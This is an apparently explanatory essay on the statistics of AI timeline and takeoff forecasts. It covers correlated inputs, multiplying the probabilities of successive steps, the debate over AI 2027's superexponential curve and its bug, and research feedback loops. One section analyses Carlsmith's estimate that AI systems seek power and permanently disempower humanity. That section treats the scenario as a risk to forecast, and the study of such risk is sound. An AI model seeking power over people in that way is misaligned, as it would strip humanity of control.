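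Perfect correlation isn't always the worst case for a percentile. With a correlation of −1, the 90th percentile of the arrival time is 12.9 years. Other kinds of dependence can push it later, but not past 15.5 years. There is a 2.5% chance that the distance exceeds 8.94 OOMs and a 7.5% chance that growth is below 0.578 OOMs a year. AI can take longer than 8.94 ÷ 0.578 = 15.5 years only if at least one of these happens, and the chance of that is at most 10%, however the inputs are related.

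Kwa writes in his METR note that his model has superhuman AI researchers arriving after 2036 only if automation responds slowly to better AI and software improvements also quickly become harder to find. Suppose each condition has a 20% chance of holding. If the two are independent, as in his simulation, the chance that both hold is 4%. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 9%. If their relationship is unknown, it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Kwa's confidence that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 therefore depends partly on his assumption that the inputs are independent.

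Limits this wide are often little help in choosing a date, but they are more useful for deciding whether a correlation needs attention. If the forecast hardly changes as the correlation goes from −1 to +1, the forecaster can treat the inputs as independent.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff

A model's outputs can be correlated with each other, just as its inputs can. The most important question is whether AI that arrives early also improves quickly afterwards, because that combination would leave people the least time to prepare and to react.

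In the Full Takeoff Model, takeoff is usually faster if AGI is easy to develop. Davidson argues that the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks must then be fairly small, and that developers can also cross it faster. The largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, and developers can raise this share quickly. He estimates that, without help from AI, crossing a gap of 2 orders of magnitude takes two to three years, compared with eight years for 4 orders of magnitude. Developers can cover about half of the smaller gap by using more of the existing chips. When he lowered the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the 90th percentile of takeoff length fell from 12.5 to 6.1 years.

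Early AGI goes with fast takeoff across the simulation as a whole because the training requirement varies so much between runs. For a given requirement, however, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AGI, as Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* points out. Someone who became confident about the requirement should therefore expect a weaker link between early AGI and fast takeoff, or even a link between early AGI and slow takeoff.

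The AI Futures Model covers a later period, after AI has taken over coding. One measure of how aggressive a run is is how long each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes relative to the one before, if only AI's judgement about research improves. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's inputs, 17% of all runs in the December 2025 model were at least that aggressive, but the AI Futures Project found that the share was 35% among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. These figures imply that a superhuman coder in 2027 was about 2.6 times as likely in the aggressive runs as in the others. Multiplying the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 by the overall 17% would therefore understate the chance of both by about half. Even so, about two-thirds of the early runs were less aggressive than AI 2027.

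The forecasters give two reasons for the link. First, some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so they bring its arrival forward and speed up what follows. Second, the forecasters entered correlations between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research judgement. The difference between 17% and 35% therefore partly reflects an assumption built into the model.

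Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, reasoned in line with this assumption in 2026. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that the AI model Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project reports that Halstead took this as evidence that human-level coding was nearer too. If the inputs are normally distributed, their correlation determines the size of such an update. With a correlation of 0.5, if research judgement turns out to improve one standard deviation faster than expected, the best estimate for coding rises by half a standard deviation. If the inputs were independent, the estimate for coding wouldn't change.

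Daniel Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link runs in this direction. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he wrote that part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to reach the milestone will also use compute inefficiently, which presumably leaves AI a lot of room to improve them. He said he wanted to think about this more, and gave no numbers.

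Kokotajlo's argument doesn't necessarily contradict the Full Takeoff Model, because the two cover different periods. Davidson measures takeoff up to AGI, and a late arrival slows it because developers have already used up the easy increases in training compute. Kokotajlo is describing the period after the Automated Coder, when a large stock of chips can run many copies of the AI. Davidson similarly estimates that if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, there will be enough compute afterwards to run about ten trillion copies. If it takes less than 10²⁸, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. Late arrival could therefore mean a slow approach to AGI and a fast takeoff afterwards.

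A forecaster who adjusts the arrival dates by hand can easily lose the link between arrival date and takeoff length by drawing a takeoff length separately for each new date. Halstead avoided this by reweighting whole runs, so each kept its own takeoff. His model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. In a simplified version with three periods, runs in which the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 would count 0.86 times, runs with arrivals from 2030 to 2034 once, and runs with later arrivals twice. But this method preserves the model's link even if it is wrong, so if Kokotajlo's doubt is justified, the later runs that now count double have takeoffs that are too slow.

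## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Some forecasters choose a year instead of calculating one, then list the steps that must happen for AI to reach a milestone by that year and multiply their probabilities. The result can be very low even if every step looks fairly likely, so it depends heavily on how the forecaster divides the question into steps.

### The chain rule

The probability that three steps all happen is:

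P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

By the chain rule, the probability that any two events A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. To estimate the probability of B given A, the forecaster assumes A has happened. Suppose A happens in 60 of 100 equally likely futures, B also happens in 60, and both happen in 45. B then happens in 45 of the 60 futures with A, so its probability given A is 75%, and 60% × 75% gives the correct answer of 45%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 36%, which would be right only if A and B were independent.

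In a chain of ten steps, the forecaster has to estimate the tenth probability for a world in which the first nine steps have all succeeded. That world may look very different from today's.

### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. This is a stricter standard than Cotra's transformative AI.

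| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
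| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The two forecasters tried to make each estimate conditional. They think companies in a world on track for this kind of AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, so their 46% is well above the probability they would give without that assumption. They also think disruptive wars and regulation would be more likely in such a world.

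The two forecasters acknowledge that almost any ten-step forecast will give low odds. Their ten probabilities have a geometric average of 58%, meaning that ten steps at 58% each would give the same product. A total of 10% would require an average of 79%, and 50% would require 93%. The method can still produce high totals. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, and the forecasters expect much higher odds for deadlines after 2043.

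### How small errors compound

The table shows the probability that every step succeeds, if all the steps have the same conditional probability:

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 26.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 53.1% | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 59.9% |

Few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance when they judge a new technology. But if a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 60% chance when the right number is 80%, the final probability is about 18 times too low.

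As with growth rates, it matters whether the errors go in the same direction. If each estimate is off by a factor of 1.33 and is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If the forecaster is consistently too cautious, the product is off by the full factor of 18.

### A shared cause

Suppose all ten steps depend on how hard advanced AI is to develop. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. The forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely. Every step then has an overall probability of 60%, and multiplying these gives 0.6%. The correct calculation finds the product for each case and averages the two:

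(0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) ÷ 2 = 17%

This is 29 times as high, although no step's overall probability has changed. Nearly all of the 17% comes from the easy case, in which all ten steps succeed about a third of the time.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each step. Every success is evidence that AI is easy to develop, so it raises the probability of the next one:

| Step | Overall probability | Probability, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
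|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 89% | 30% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 17% |

The third column is difficult to work out by intuition, and it is often easier to estimate the shared cause first. A commenter in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggested that a shared cause in many projects is how hard and how competently people are trying to succeed.

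Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, for instance when both need the same money. Two steps with a 60% chance each may then have as little as a 20% chance of both succeeding.

### Objections to the 2043 forecast

Multiplying is right only if AI needs every step. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Paul Christiano objected that compute and algorithms mostly substitute for each other, so very good algorithms can make up for expensive chips. He compared the method to calculating the chance that a sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average as the chance that all five are above their own averages. If the quantities are independent, that gives 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the correct answer is 50%.

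Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this doesn't help, and he is right about his analogy, in which each of the five quantities has a 50% chance of being above its average regardless of the others. The 3% is the correct probability that all five are above average, but that is not the event in question.

The same problem arises with orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose AI needs 6 OOMs of progress, and hardware and software are each expected to provide 3, with equal and independent uncertainty. The chance that each provides at least 3 is 25%, but the chance that together they provide at least 6 is 50%. Models that add up effective compute avoid this mistake.

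Christiano partly withdrew the criticism after noticing that the step about running costs allows for algorithms much more efficient than the brain. But this left him unsure what the first two steps were for, since cheap human-equivalent AI would seem to require them anyway. If the 16% already covered all three steps, the final probability would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. That is still low, so the disagreement is also about the 16% itself, the number Christiano was most sceptical of. It relies on a very high estimate of the brain's computing power, and he pointed out that AI already matches people on many visual tasks with far less computation than such an estimate would suggest.

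He also doubted that wars and pandemics belong in the chain, because they would delay AI rather than prevent it. Sanders explained that the percentages are the chances that such events don't delay AI beyond 2043, and that he expects most wars and pandemics wouldn't delay it that long. But he thought that if AI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive close to the deadline, so even a moderate delay could push it past. Christiano thought that a forecaster who lists events that slow AI down should also list considerations that speed it up.

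Another commenter tried this with three events: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting AI back on track when it would otherwise miss the deadline, the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it rises to about 3%. The commenter conceded that if AI is likely to miss 2043 by decades, getting it back on track is harder than derailing it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had given such scenarios no explicit probability and that it was reasonable to do so.

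The same commenter found a step that wasn't fully conditional. Much of the war risk in the forecast comes from a possible conflict over Taiwan, where companies make most advanced chips today. But the fifth step already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. The forecasters accepted that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. Correcting this wouldn't change much by itself, because even if nothing could derail progress, the first five steps multiply to only 1.1%.

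Most of the disagreement is therefore about those five steps. Sanders suggested that the main difference was how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. AI that speeds up research would help with algorithms, running costs, robots and chips at once. It would be a shared cause like the one in the example, and the five probabilities would have to rise steeply from one step to the next.

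### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win.

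Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that often occur together:

- Forecasters multiply overall probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even those who know the rule rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their views less than seeing one.
- They treat a step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so each extra step lowers the total. A sceptic will also be tempted to add more steps.

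People who have learned to be wary of overconfidence are especially likely to make the third mistake. To match the market in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed to assign something like 90% to one remaining stage and 80% to the other, which might have sounded reckless.

The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low in August 2015. The total could still have been 2% with a 74% chance of passing the last two stages if the chance of passing the first four was about 3%, instead of the 6% Silver's numbers implied. The later odds show only that the probabilities for the last two stages were too low for a candidate who had already passed the first four.

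Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, is unlikely to work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was much more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That is a fair request, since two examples can't show whether multiplying the probabilities of steps is less accurate than other methods.

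Kaufman's defence still leaves the difficulty of conditioning each step on the success of the earlier ones. A reader noted that his early steps had only about a 3% chance of all going well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely.

### When an outcome really needs many conditions

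In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and got about 5%. He discusses all three of Yudkowsky's problems and accepts that they could affect the estimate. But he replies that some outcomes do require many conditions, and that forecasting the outcome directly can hide them. A possible bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

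Forecasting experience partly supports him. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft wrote that good forecasters often break questions down this way, although the longest chain the commenter remembered using had four steps. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as wars, and listing the conditions for such events corrects for this.

Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the forum discussion, he said the alternative routes he had in mind make up no more than about half of the total risk, which would put the total at 10% or less.

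To test whether the number of steps mattered, he regrouped the six into three and estimated them again:

| Condition | Six steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI that plans strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it, and safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 80% × 40% = 32% | 35% |
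| AI systems seek power, do great damage, permanently disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 65% × 40% × 95% = 25% | 20% |
| **All conditions** | **5.1%** | **4.6%** |

The totals agree, but Carlsmith had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six steps. He doubts the exercise does much to prevent bias. A stronger test would use people who had never seen the longer list.

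His estimate is also very uncertain. The total is about 0.1% with low estimates for every step and about 40% with high ones. A 2.7-fold difference in each of the six steps, such as 32% compared with 86%, is enough to produce this 400-fold range.

Some critics think the choice of which outcome to break into steps biases the result. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, when one could also list what must go right for humanity to become safe. If safety requires many steps too, multiplying their probabilities would make safety look unlikely. The two estimates can't both be right if the probabilities of catastrophe, safety and outcomes that are neither don't add up to 100%.

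### Four checks for the reader

1. **Are the steps necessary?** Imagine that one step fails and all the others go very well. If AI could still reach the milestone, the step doesn't belong in the chain as it stands. Where good algorithms can make up for scarce chips, the forecaster should estimate both quantities and calculate how often they are enough together.

2. **Are the probabilities conditional?** The forecaster should be able to explain how the success of the earlier steps changed each later estimate. A historical average, such as the frequency of depressions, may not apply to a world where AI is already doing much of the work.

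3. **Does the forecast count other routes?** The full probability includes the cases where a step fails:

   P(outcome) = P(step) × P(outcome, given the step) + P(no step) × P(outcome, given no step)

Suppose a step has a 60% chance of success, and the outcome has a 10% chance if the step succeeds and 5% if it fails. The total is 6% + 2% = 8%, but a forecaster who ignores the chance of the outcome after a failed step gets 6%. Listing too many routes to the outcome makes the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, but if the correct figure is 2% each, the total is 18%.

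4. **Does regrouping change the answer?** Combine the steps into two or three larger ones and estimate those without looking at the old numbers. Someone who gives ten steps 60% each should give a group of three about 22% and a group of four about 13%. If 60% still feels right for each group, the total jumps from 0.6% to 22% just because there are fewer steps. The shorter list isn't necessarily more accurate, since a large step can hide conditions that the longer list made visible. But until the forecaster has found out which estimates are wrong, neither total is reliable.

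## Feedback loops and curves that run to infinity

Sanders and Christiano traced much of their disagreement about 2043 to how quickly AI will improve itself. Self-improvement is a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. An error in the strength of the feedback compounds with every round, while an error in the starting point or the target can have little effect on the predicted date. Errors behave the same way in any growth curve that speeds up by itself, even if the model doesn't include a cause for the speed-up. The time-horizon curve in AI 2027 is the most disputed example.

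### A horizon that becomes infinite after 45 months

The AI 2027 time-horizon model starts in spring 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that the best public AI then completed 80% of the time. The horizon has to grow to the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time, or 250 hours, and Eli Lifland chose ten working years, or 20,000 hours. In 40% of Jurkovic's runs and 45% of Lifland's, growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the central case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the next three take 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months.

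The time for n doublings is therefore a geometric series:

total = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives the same series shifted by one place. Subtracting it from the original removes everything except the first and last terms, leaving 0.1 × total = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so:

total = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months without ever passing it. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the horizon is infinite by about the end of 2028. In general:

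infinity point = first doubling time ÷ fraction by which each doubling shortens

This formula doesn't include the starting horizon or the target. As titotal points out, a forecaster could set the starting horizon to one nanosecond and the target to a trillion years, and the curve would still reach the superhuman coder milestone before the end of 2029.

Rearranging the series gives the horizon after t months as 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). Halfway to the infinity point, the horizon is about 24 hours, and nine-tenths of the way there it is about 470 working years. Past 45 months the formula breaks down because it raises a negative number to a fractional power. titotal got a complex number after entering a date in 2030.

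### Which errors disappear and which grow

These times leave out any speed-up of research by AI:

| Each doubling shorter by | Time to 250 hours | Time to 20,000 hours | Difference | Infinity point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | 28 months | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 15 | 90 months |
| 10% (AI 2027) | 29 | 37 | 8 | 45 months |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 2 | 22.5 months |

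Jurkovic and Lifland disagree about the target by a factor of 80. This shifts the date by 28 months on an exponential curve, but by only about eight on the AI 2027 curve, because the extra doublings come late, when each takes only a month or so. Lifland's own 80% interval for the target is far wider, running from one month of work to 1,200 years. That interval would spread the date over 62 months on an exponential curve, but over only 13 on the AI 2027 curve. A reader who saw only the narrow spread of dates might think the forecasters had a good idea of what a superhuman coder requires.

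Uncertainty about the target no longer matters, but the infinity point still depends on two uncertain inputs, the first doubling time and how much each doubling time shortens. The infinity point is directly proportional to the first doubling time, so the 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months puts it 25 to 90 months away. It is inversely proportional to the shortening, so an error in the shortening can delay it by more than an equal error in the other direction brings it forward, as with a distance divided by a growth rate. Raising the shortening from 10% to 15% brings the infinity point forward by 15 months, while lowering it to 5% pushes it back by 45. At 2%, the infinity point is nearly 19 years away.

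The mildest test of these properties is to change the starting value, which people can at least measure. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds and reran the whole simulation. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The most likely year in the published forecast with Lifland's inputs was also 2026.

The new starting point is 60 billion times lower, which adds 36 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years, but on the superexponential curve they delay the 250-hour target by only 15 months. In the simulation, runs with short first doublings and strong research speed-ups still finished very early, but the median moved to 2035. Superexponential runs make up less than half of the total, so with such a low start the median falls among the exponential runs, where each extra doubling takes its full time.

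### The dispute about the curve

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo answered the nanosecond test in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. They argue that the test lowers the starting horizon but should also change the initial doubling time. In their view, doubling time depends on what AI can already do, so if doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, they must have taken longer at shorter horizons. Anyone who lowers the start should therefore shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

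With this correction, the forecast depends heavily on the starting time horizon. From 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity in 163 years. If the true horizon in 2025 was 7.5 minutes, which is a realistic error, the first doubling takes five months and delays every later date by the same amount. Without the correction, that error delays the 250-hour target by only about a month and a half.

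The forecasters are in effect saying that the inputs are correlated, with a low start requiring a long doubling time. The program did not link the two, so users could easily produce nonsense. The defence also assumes that doublings get easier as the horizon grows, which titotal disputes. titotal accepts that a curve can be useful over a short stretch even if it breaks down later, but wants evidence that this one describes AI.

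AI 2027 gave several reasons for its superexponential curve, including that companies now release their models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this is evidence against the curve. If GPT-4 was released seven months after training and recent models only one month after, then release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Another reason was the faster trend METR had measured for 2024 and 2025. titotal replied that this could be a temporary bump, or a switch to a faster but still exponential trend. The forecasters agree that the data are weak evidence and say they rely mainly on two conceptual arguments.

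#### Is an infinite horizon possible?

The first argument is that AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below the threshold. If developers reach such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument in the paper that introduced the measure.

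titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person with an enormous number of years could accomplish a great deal. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If the horizon measures how difficult a task is in itself, some tasks will always be too hard. Lifland and Kokotajlo use it to compare AI with people, so the AI only has to do what people can do, within limits on time and computing power that grow with the length of the task.

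They support this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster. In the time an ordinary programmer needs to try a task once, a fast one can try it 100 times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, which is above the 80% threshold. But the calculation assumes that the programmers recognise when they have succeeded and that the attempts are independent. They may not be independent, because a programmer who lacks a necessary idea may fail every time for the same reason.

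The second argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, which are skills people use repeatedly within a single project. An AI that gets better at them improves on all long tasks at once. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which has to be learned piece by piece. titotal expects the opposite for today's AI, because it learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for one-week jobs than for one-year jobs.

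Recent experience partly supports the forecasters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that 50%-reliability time horizons are already growing superexponentially for software tasks whose results are easy to check. AI can keep finding and correcting its own mistakes on these tasks, so their length is not much of an obstacle. On many other tasks, poor judgement and difficulty recognising its errors still hold it back.

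Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish how much less time each doubling takes than the last, and the forecast depends on that number. A 2% reduction per doubling also leads to an infinite horizon. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and speed up only near the end, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider possible but less likely.

Lifland used his own experience of programming to estimate how much progress each doubling takes relative to the last, without first working out what his answers would imply. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave about 93%. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave 70%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinity point is 64 months away at 93% and 15 months away at 70%. Lifland says that this isn't strong evidence, but that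 there is little other evidence available.

#### What the forecasters changed

When Lifland gave the shortening a range in May 2025, the median moved by only about a month. A range adds both early and late runs, so it affects the spread more than the median. In the same update, the probability of superexponential growth rose with the time horizon. Growth was superexponential from the start in only 25% of the runs but became so later in most of the others, so the chance that it would do so at some point was about 90%. titotal saw no reason for the delayed version. The recent data can't support it, since growth in those runs is still exponential today.

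By December, the forecasters thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They kept the same type of curve for the AI Futures Model but made it less steep, with each doubling taking a median of 92% as long as the last, instead of 90%. They also raised the present doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. The new model measures doublings in effective compute instead of months, but if effective compute grows steadily, the two changes together raise the time until the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to between 69 and 75. At 92%, each extra month in the present doubling time adds 12.5 months to that total.

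### The research speed-up and its bug

AI 2027's time-horizon model also has an explicit feedback loop in every run. As AI gets closer to the superhuman coder, it speeds up algorithmic research, so even the runs labelled "exponential" grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. AI Futures Project has since added a note to the forecast clarifying this.

The program first calculates how many months the remaining progress would take at the 2024 pace. It then moves forward one day at a time and counts each day as more than a day's progress. Half of the progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and only the algorithmic half speeds up. The speed-up of algorithmic research starts at a factor of about 1.1 and, in Lifland's median estimate, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

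titotal ran this part of the model backwards. Since 2025 is not a special year, the equation should also give sensible values for the past. Instead, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Far enough back, the speed-up even fell below 1, as if AI had once slowed researchers down. To keep the published equation and still get 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, titotal calculated, the speed-up from a superhuman coder would have to be just 1.17.

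Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain over working without AI, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, and then add 1. The program interpolated the whole factor. If x is the share of the distance that AI has covered, the two versions are:

published program: speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)ˣ

intended: speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)ˣ

| Share of the distance covered | Published program | Intended |
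|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| −25% (in the past) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree today and at the end, so checking only those values would not have revealed the error. They differ in between, and through the feedback loop that difference shifts the forecast by months. If the superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace, which is roughly the model's median, it arrives after about 31 months with the published equation and 39 with the intended one. AI Futures Project found that the correction moved the median by nine months in the full simulation.

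The corrected equation agrees much better with six people's estimates of past speed-ups, including Lifland's and Kokotajlo's. It also improves the superexponential curve's fit to past time horizons, though the forecasters admit this was largely luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. The exponential curve now fits the earliest data worse.

The loop also left out the fact that software improvements get harder to find, which was a larger error than the bug. Fixing it in May 2025 added 13 months to the median. The corrections and improvements prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. titotal had called the model "bad", but the forecasters consider revisions of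 this size normal in a young field. Even a two-month error would be large for someone planning around 2027, and most of the 27-month shift came from the equations.

### The loop in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters replaced the interpolated speed-up with a chain of equations that calculates it. The chain goes round in these steps:

1. Training compute and software efficiency, S, together give effective compute.
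2. Effective compute determines which coding tasks AI can do. The tasks substitute for each other only slightly, so the ones that still need people hold back the rest.
3. It also determines AI's research judgement, which the forecasters call "research taste". This is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. AI replaces the researchers whose judgement it exceeds, beginning with the weakest.
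4. Coding work and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so four times as many coders count only about twice as much.
5. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the quality of the judgement behind them.
6. Research effort raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the next round begins.

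The sixth step uses this equation, in which S′ is the rate at which software efficiency increases:

S′ = S^(1−β) × research effort

The input β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is research effort ÷ S^β. β was in effect zero in the AI 2027 timelines model. With the new model's median of 0.315, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same research effort by about 20%, so research effort has to keep rising to keep growth steady.

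### When better judgement is enough

Once AI has taken over coding, more coding help adds less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. AI Futures Project therefore asks whether improvements in research judgement alone could keep progress accelerating, a scenario it calls a taste-only singularity.

To find the condition, suppose that computing power and coding stay fixed. Effective compute then rises only through S. Let m be the number of times research judgement doubles for each doubling of effective compute, so judgement is proportional to S^m. Research effort is then proportional to S^m too, and the equation becomes:

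S′ ∝ S^(1−β) × S^m = S^(1+m−β)

growth rate = S′/S ∝ S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If m is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows down.

The same algebra shows by how much. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−m). Judgement doubles once for every 1/m doublings of software efficiency. The time for each doubling of judgement, compared with the one before, is therefore:

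b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the median inputs, m is 0.248 and b is 2^0.27, or about 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so in the median case judgement alone doesn't sustain the acceleration. It would if m were 27% higher.

Three uncertain estimates determine b: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than typical researchers', how fast AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find. In 38% of the runs with Lifland's inputs, together they put b below 1, so each doubling was faster than the last.

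Other takeoff models express the same threshold in different symbols. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, is greater than 1. The value of r depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In the AI Futures Model's simplified case, r corresponds to m/β, which is 0.79 for the median inputs. AI 2027's takeoff model used 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, so b was between 0.64 and 0.78, and progress always accelerated.

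### Fast and slow groups

When b is below 1, the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, just like AI 2027's time horizons, and their sum is finite. When b is above 1, they grow without limit. If the first doubling takes six months, further doublings take this long in total:

| b | 10 doublings (a factor of about 1,000) | 20 doublings (a factor of about a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
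| 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 93 |

In the first row, the second ten doublings take less than three weeks. In the last row, they take 80 years.

If every run in the AI Futures Project's distribution started with this six-month doubling and nothing else affected progress, the 17% of runs with b below 0.7 would complete 20 doublings in under 1.7 years. All of the 38% with b below 1 would do so within ten years, while half of the runs would need more than 93. Only the remaining 12% would take between ten and 93 years. These runs have values of b between 1.0 and 1.2, in the middle of the distribution, where the loop turns a small difference in b into a difference of decades.

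A single run with median inputs would land in the slow group and would not show that more than a third of the runs are fast. The average of the two groups would not represent either one. The delta method also fails here, as it does near other thresholds. A forecaster should report the probability of each group and the range within it.

#### What softens the split

Computing power doesn't stay fixed in the full model, and its growth keeps the slow runs moving. If it grows at a steady rate and m is below β, software efficiency eventually settles at a steady rate too. Counting only the effect through research judgement, that rate is:

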